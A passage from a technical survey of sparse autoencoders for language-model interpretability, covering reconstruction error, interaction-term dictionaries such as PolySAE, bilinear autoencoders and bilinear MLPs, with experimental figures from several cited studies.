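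A simpler possibility is that some of the lost latents never represented shovels and correctly switched off. The word before the noun is "a" in "This is a shovel" but "yellow" in "This is a yellow shovel". A latent that records "a" as the previous word, like Olah's prev(X), should therefore switch off when "yellow" is added, and so should a latent for a noun directly after an article. This would also explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. Comparing "yellow shovel" with a phrase containing an equally long but meaningless modifier would help distinguish these latents from ones that do represent shovels.

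Other changes to a prompt also shift latents systematically. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, rewrote 1,000 prompts without changing the underlying request and compared the results in 27 SAEs. In all 27, extra context or formatting caused larger recurring shifts than small edits to words or punctuation. The latents that had shifted most consistently responded in the expected direction 95% of the time on new rewrites, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents.

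These shifts affect tools built on SAEs. Mei and Ma trained linear safety classifiers on the latents of two models, then froze the classifiers. In Gemma 3 4B, the consistently shifting latents changed the classifier's score by an average of 0.240 each on new rewrites, compared with 0.022 for other latents with equally large weights. Some of this difference is expected, because they chose the first group for moving a lot. Still, the result means that a classifier's largest weights are a poor guide to which latents will change its verdict when someone rephrases a request.

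### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is everything the latents don't account for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what it contains in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They use "dark matter" to mean the error itself, but Wattenberg and Viégas use the term differently.

In their main test, Engels and colleagues checked whether a linear function of the activation can predict the SAE's error. If the model uses a direction that the dictionary lacks, the error contains that direction, and a linear function can recover it from the original activation. They fitted such functions to 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the functions predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector. Separate linear functions predicted 70% to 95% of the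 variation in its squared length.

The paper summarises the first result as "about half", but the range is more informative. The percentages are averages over the vector's coordinates, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that this differs from the share of total error when some coordinates vary more than others. The SAEs systematically shrink their reconstructions by about 10%, which would be easy to predict, but this alone doesn't explain the predicted error. Pure shrinkage would make that error point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

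Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. Error can be linear in this sense even when the underlying features interact. In the three-dimensional example from the first section, the model adds (0, 0, 2) when blue and square are both present. A dictionary with latents only for "blue" and "square" leaves this component as its error. The component depends nonlinearly on the two features, but it counts as linear error because it can be read directly from the activation's third coordinate. If a dictionary lacks a latent for a combination, the resulting error is therefore more likely to be in the linear part.

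The linearly predictable part of SAE error seems to consist at least partly of features that a larger or more specialised dictionary would learn. It shrank as dictionaries grew, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller and less linearly predictable error on such text than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B.

The nonlinear part of the error is harder to reduce. In the middle layers, with a fixed number of active latents, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one dictionary. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. A slower but more accurate method of choosing the active latents lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but barely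 changed the nonlinear part.

This makes undiscovered linear features an unlikely explanation for most of the nonlinear error, but it doesn't show what causes that error. The SAE's encoder is itself nonlinear, so its mistakes can produce nonlinear error even if the model's activations are perfect sums of features. Dense components that no sparse dictionary can describe could also produce it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* quotes a formula from the same research for the share of variance that an SAE with N latents leaves unexplained at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

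$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

The formula gives an error of about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for 1,048,576, so a dictionary 64 times as large removes less than a third of the error. By the same formula, 18.6% would remain however large the dictionary became. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, and it applies to this kind of SAE with a similar number of active latents. Larger dictionaries also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

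### How much the missing part matters

The usual test replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives the figures for a widely used SAE with 16,384 latents:

| Activation at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 |
| SAE reconstruction | 3.05 |
| Removed | 12.44 |

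The reconstruction explains only 75% of the variance, but the SAE "recovers" (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or 99%, of the loss. The score is this high mainly because removing the activation raises the loss so much, to 12.44. Using the reconstruction raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 10% on average (geometric mean). More recent SAEs have similar scores. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reports 97% to 99% for dictionaries of about the same size.

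Engels and colleagues added the two parts of the error back to the reconstruction separately. Each part reduced the damage roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part isn't just harmless noise.

Other experiments show that a component's variance can be a poor guide to its effect on the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the direction with the most variance had no effect on behaviour after the first token, yet an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to it, compared with two in an SAE trained to preserve the model's output. In another experiment, a component with only 6% to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector had most of the vector's effect. Swapping it for another concept's component put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector.

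The same mismatch appears when whole dictionaries are compared. The SAEs in *ReSAE* (2026) explain less variance than standard ones but preserve predictions better when they replace several layers at once. The reconstructions in *ScopeSAE* (2026) give better predictions than the original activations. Adding back the part of the reconstruction error orthogonal to a prediction-relevant direction raised the loss by 0.33, which reversed the improvement.

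A small error also doesn't show that the dictionary has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with parts of them kept at random values, and they still reconstructed activations well. In an automated test of how well descriptions predict when latents fire, these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

An average over ordinary text can also hide an SAE's failure to capture a rare combination. If a component for one phrase matters on one token in 100,000, and omitting it raises the loss there by 5, the average rises by only 0.00005. To find such omissions, researchers have to measure the effect of the SAE's error on texts where the combination occurs. Attribution graphs, which show errors as nodes, give one indication of how much influence can pass through these errors on individual prompts. In an 18-layer model, 39% of the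 weighted influence from input to output ran through at least one error node.

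## Dictionaries that include interaction terms

A dictionary could multiply latents together as well as add them. One reason to try this is the result in the previous section that Ma and colleagues predicted the joint effects of latents better when they gave every pair its own term. However, they fitted those terms separately for each prompt, and the terms described the model's output. A dictionary needs one set of terms that describes activations across all texts.

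### A decoder that multiplies latents

PolySAE, developed by Koromilas and colleagues, keeps the ordinary encoder and adds quadratic and cubic terms to the decoder:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2\,y_2 + \lambda_3\,y_3$$

The vector y₂ is built from products of two activations and y₃ from products of three. The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are also learned during training, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

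A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. Giving each pair its own direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would take about 103 billion numbers. PolySAE instead gives each latent a short list of numbers, u_i, with 64 entries for GPT-2 Small. To get the quadratic term, it multiplies each active latent's list by its activation, adds the lists up, squares every entry of the total, and uses a matrix C to turn the result into a vector the size of the activation. With two active latents, this gives

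$$y_2 = C\,(z_i u_i + z_j u_j)^2 = C\,\big(z_i^2\,u_i^2 + 2 z_i z_j\,u_i u_j + z_j^2\,u_j^2\big)$$

where the squares and products of lists apply entry by entry. The middle part is the cross term, which is zero unless both latents fire. The other two parts each depend on one latent, so they cancel in the four-term contrast. They make a latent's contribution change direction as it fires more strongly, which has nothing to do with combining features.

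Suppose each list has two entries, (1, 2) for "star" and (3, 1) for "coffee", and each latent has an activation of 1 when it fires.

| Active latents | Sum of lists | After squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Star | (1, 2) | (1, 4) |
| Coffee | (3, 1) | (9, 1) |
| Both | (4, 3) | (16, 9) |
| Interaction | (0, 0) | (6, 4) |

On its own, "star" contributes (1, 4). If "coffee" is already active, adding "star" changes the total from (9, 1) to (16, 9), a contribution of (7, 8). A latent's effect on the reconstruction in PolySAE therefore depends on which other latents are active.

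The short lists also restrict what the decoder can express. In all four models that Koromilas and colleagues tested, the ordinary part of the decoder uses longer versions of the same lists, with as many entries as the activation has dimensions. A latent's ordinary direction therefore determines its list, as long as the matrix that converts lists into directions is invertible, as almost all square matrices are. So y₂ and y₃ depend only on the ordinary sum Σ z_i d_i, and two sets of latents with the same sum get the same reconstruction. PolySAE is in effect an ordinary decoder followed by a fixed nonlinear function, and it can't set the interaction between "star" and "coffee" independently of their directions.

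### Better probing, similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues trained SAEs with and without the extra terms on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They used three kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, each with 16,384 latents.

They then classified texts with a single latent in six tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or the sentiment of a product review. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and SAE, the F1 score rose by about 8 points. The gain was much smaller for the largest model, Gemma 2 2B. With TopK SAEs, which keep the 64 most active latents, its average score rose from 67.7 to 68.4, and it fell on two of the six tasks.

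The paper also reports how much each score improves when the classifier can use five latents. Adding those improvements gives the following scores for the TopK SAEs:

| Model | Standard, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | Standard, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
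| Gemma 2 2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

Averaged over all 12 combinations, PolySAE's lead falls from 8.3 points with one latent to 5.5 with five, and on Gemma with TopK the lead becomes a 7-point deficit. Part of PolySAE's advantage is that its single latents hold information that an ordinary SAE spreads over several.

The classifiers use only the encoder's output, so they test the interaction terms indirectly. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that these terms absorb context-dependent variation, so each latent can stay closer to one concept. This is plausible, but other training details also matter. On GPT-2 Small, requiring the columns of the table of lists to be orthogonal raised F1 by 2.9 points without adding any terms to the decoder. Training an ordinary SAE with the same constraint would show how much of the gain comes from the interaction terms.

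The new terms mostly didn't reduce the reconstruction error, as they should have if activations contained large components that only appear when two features combine. To two decimal places, the error was higher with PolySAE in seven of the 12 combinations, lower in three (all Matryoshka SAEs) and equal in two. The share of the model's predictive performance that the reconstruction preserves changed by at most 0.003. Lists longer than 64 entries didn't improve reconstruction in GPT-2 Small either. Ordinary latents may already cover most feature combinations, or PolySAE's restricted products may be the wrong form for them.

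### Starbucks and other pairs

In the Starbucks example, the word "Starbucks" follows a question about beer with an espresso shot poured over the top. At that word, PolySAE activates one latent for "star" and another for "coffee" and "tea", and the two interact strongly. The ordinary SAE's latent in the same place responds most to names such as "Apple" and "Google". This isn't obviously a worse description, since Starbucks is a company.

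Other pairs include "genetic" with "mod" on "genetically-modified", and "field" with "University" on "Fairfield University". "Field" has little to do with the meaning of "Fairfield", so some latents in these pairs may be responding to spelling. The same could be true of "star" in "Starbucks".

PolySAE can't always distinguish the brand from a chance co-occurrence, because its cross term depends only on how strongly the latents fire. If both latents fire as strongly at an unrelated token as they do for the brand, the decoder adds the same cross term. PolySAE can separate the two cases only if the encoder already responds differently to them.

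To check whether the interactions merely reflect how often latents fire together, the team compared that count with the size of each pair's cross term. The correlation was 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same count. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because covariance itself measures firing together. A fairer baseline would come from the decoder's weights, as the cross term does. One example is the inner product of two latents' directions.

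A correlation near zero shows that the interaction terms aren't a copy of co-occurrence counts, but random weights would probably also give a correlation near zero. Two features that never fire together still get a cross term from their two lists, which training shaped for other purposes. This term can be large and meaningless, like the virtual weights between latents that are never active on the same text.

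Koromilas and colleagues also estimated how many interactions are interpretable. Among the 10,000 latents with the most total activation, 292,361 pairs had a non-negligible interaction. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of these pairs from 0 to 1, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. They conclude that PolySAE adds at least 8,550 compositional concepts to the dictionary.

That conclusion goes too far, because GPT-4o-mini had no information about what the cross term adds to the reconstruction. For each pair, it was given the words that most activate each latent and sentences in which both were active, and it rated how well the sentences matched the combined concept. Two latents for "football" and "conference" could score well on a sentence about a football conference even if their cross term were zero. The evaluation lacks a comparison with pairs that often fire together but interact weakly.

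### Steering without the cross term

Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts, using 12 prompts for each. For each concept, they added the directions of its two latents to the activation at every token and checked how highly the model ranked a target word. PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in three. They did better than the ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts.

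For the concepts "Canada" and "oil", for example, PolySAE led the model to complete a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with the target, "Keystone XL". The ordinary SAE's directions produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", another Canadian oil pipeline. The concepts came from the team's own examples of PolySAE interactions, so the comparison may favour PolySAE.

The steering vector in this experiment was d_i + d_j, the sum of the two ordinary directions. It left out the cross term, so the experiment doesn't test whether the learned interaction directions steer the model, although the paper presents it as evidence that they do. The experiment does show that PolySAE's separate latents have useful directions, and that adding them can be enough to evoke a combined concept. A test of the interaction would compare four conditions: no steering, the two ordinary directions, the cross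 term alone, and all three together.

### Why a good fit isn't evidence of multiplication

Even if the cross term did affect the model, the model might not be multiplying features. Any function of two features a and b that are each 0 or 1 equals a constant plus multiples of a, b and ab. For example, the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) from an earlier section equals ab in all four states, although it only adds and applies a threshold.

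The two differ when features vary in strength. If both features double from 1 to 2, the product rises from 1 to 4, while the neuron's output rises from 1 to 3. Varying the strengths in a real model could therefore help identify the mechanism.

A cross term can also correct for overlap between latents in the dictionary. Suppose two latents have related meanings, and both of their directions include a component for "company". When both fire, the ordinary sum includes that component twice, and a negative cross term can remove the excess. The interaction is then a property of the dictionary, and the model may only have added separate features. As with the blue-square latent, only a measurement on the model itself can show whether it computes an interaction.

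### Products in the encoder

The product can instead determine when a latent fires. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each latent has two parent units in the encoder, and its activation is the square root of the product of their activations, so it fires only if both parents do. For example, three colour units and three shape units would produce nine latents for coloured shapes, so the encoder needs fewer parameters than if it computed all nine separately.

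The reconstruction explained slightly less variance. Each latent still has one fixed decoder direction. The method builds composed latents more efficiently and records their parents, but it doesn't measure whether the model's representation of a blue square contains anything beyond blue and square.

### Products between inputs

Bilinear autoencoders multiply the coordinates of the activation instead of multiplying latents. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary to rebuild the grid xxᵀ, which holds the product of every two coordinates of x. For x = (3, 4), the grid is

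$$\begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix}$$

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed the method further. Their simplest latents square a projection of the activation onto one direction. Composite latents add or subtract several such squares:

$$z_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,(w_j \cdot x)^2$$

Latents with quadratic terms suit features that need several dimensions. If w₁ and w₂ are the axes of the weekday circle, (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² has the same value for all seven days, so one latent can detect any weekday. An ordinary SAE might need several latents for this, while a subspace-aware SAE would use one group. You can't tell which day it is from the latent's value, but you can from the coordinates w₁·x and w₂·x.

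On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, composite latents had lower reconstruction error than single squares at every layer tested. They also did better than an ordinary SAE in most layers, after adjusting for the different reconstruction target. That comparison wasn't at equal sparsity, because the ordinary SAE could use only 32 latents at a time, while bilinear latents have no sharp boundary between on and off. Many composite latents were close to one-dimensional, but a smaller number needed several dimensions. One latent was positive on "for" in "for instance" and "for example", and negative on "for" elsewhere.

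Training time grows with the square of the number of latents, although memory use doesn't. The method also discards the sign of the activation, since x and −x have the same grid. The rebuilt grid usually doesn't correspond to any single activation, so researchers can't directly put it back into the model and measure the effect on predictions. Neither paper tests whether the latents affect the model's behaviour.

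The latents also depend heavily on settings. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by just 15% to 50% between dictionaries, while the overall structure the dictionaries captured agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The products that a dictionary preserves are therefore much more reliable than the way it divides them into latents.

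### Products inside the model

All these dictionaries fit products to a model that may not compute products. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) changes the model so that it computes them. Each neuron in a bilinear MLP multiplies two weighted sums, (w·x)(v·x), instead of applying a nonlinear function to one. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as imposing the structure on the model.

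How much the layer writes along any chosen output direction is then

$$s = x^{T} Q\,x = \sum_{i,j} z_i\,z_j\,(d_i^{T} Q\,d_j)$$

where Q comes directly from the layer's weights. The second expression assumes that the latents reconstruct x exactly. As in the expansion of attention scores, there is one term per pair, but here both latents are at the same position. The interaction between two latents is part of the model's computation, and no separate fit is needed to find it.

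Pearce and colleagues found a circuit for negation in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output latent responds to words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its strongest input interactions pair a latent for negation with one that promotes negative words. Neither kind has much effect on its own, but if the text so far makes "bad" likely and the next word is "not", the two together push the model towards "good".

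The same circuit can be written as a weighted sum of squares, with one large positive weight (0.62) and one large negative weight (−0.66). Two such weights are what a product requires, because

$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\big]$$

An estimate from the two squares alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation overall, and 0.76 when the latent was active. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit as a clear example, but they also found that in three models with up to 335 million parameters, two squares were enough for a correlation above 0.75 with most output latents.

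This result depended on how long the SAE had trained. In one series, training 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but reduced the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. An SAE's reconstruction error can therefore be close to its final value while its latents still describe the layer's computation poorly.

The method works only on models with bilinear layers, which is its main limitation. In a small test, a model with the usual MLP layers reached the same loss as a bilinear one with 6% less training data, although the difference almost vanished for equal training time. Converting the existing model TinyLlama-1.1B to bilinear layers raised its loss by about 0.05, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 5% on average. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped after 400 million tokens.

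The analysis also relies on SAE latents to choose meaningful output directions in deeper models. It covers one layer at a time, but two bilinear layers in a row can form products of four features, so a complete list of pairs for each layer does not describe the whole model.

### Fewer latents, more pairs

PolySAE takes little extra compute, but it is harder to interpret than an ordinary SAE. On GPT-2 Small, it used about 3% more parameters, 10% more GPU memory and 20% more training time. For a token with 64 active latents, an ordinary SAE has 64 separate contributions, while PolySAE also has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, any of which may matter. The short lists make these terms quick to compute, but a researcher who wants to know what a latent does has to consider which others are active.

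Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the model represents combinations. Take 100 colours and 100 shapes:

| What the model does | With interaction terms | With one latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Adds colour and shape | 200 latents, no interactions | 10,000 latents |
| Adds a special component for five coloured shapes | 200 latents, 5 interactions | 10,000 latents, or 205 if only the special cases get their own |
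| Adds an unrelated component for every coloured shape | 200 latents, 10,000 interactions | 10,000 latents |

Interaction terms add little in the first row, because 200 ordinary latents are enough. In the second row, five dedicated latents are enough without any products, although nothing in the dictionary links them to their parts. In the last row, there are as many interactions to inspect as there would be latents. Interaction terms are most useful when many combinations follow one rule, as when "not" reverses the sentiment of many different words. A few shared products can then replace a long list of latents such as "not good" and "not safe".

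A dedicated latent is more convenient for some purposes, such as detecting one dangerous combination, because it gives a single number to monitor, while a pair of latents requires a rule for combining two. But composed latents can keep a general latent from firing on some inputs where it should, as happens in absorption. A decoder with cross terms could in principle avoid this by letting the general latent keep firing.

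PolySAE's encoder still limits how many latents can be active, so the incentive that causes those gaps remains. Koromilas and colleagues tested reconstruction and classification but not absorption, so it is unknown whether the extra terms make general latents more complete.
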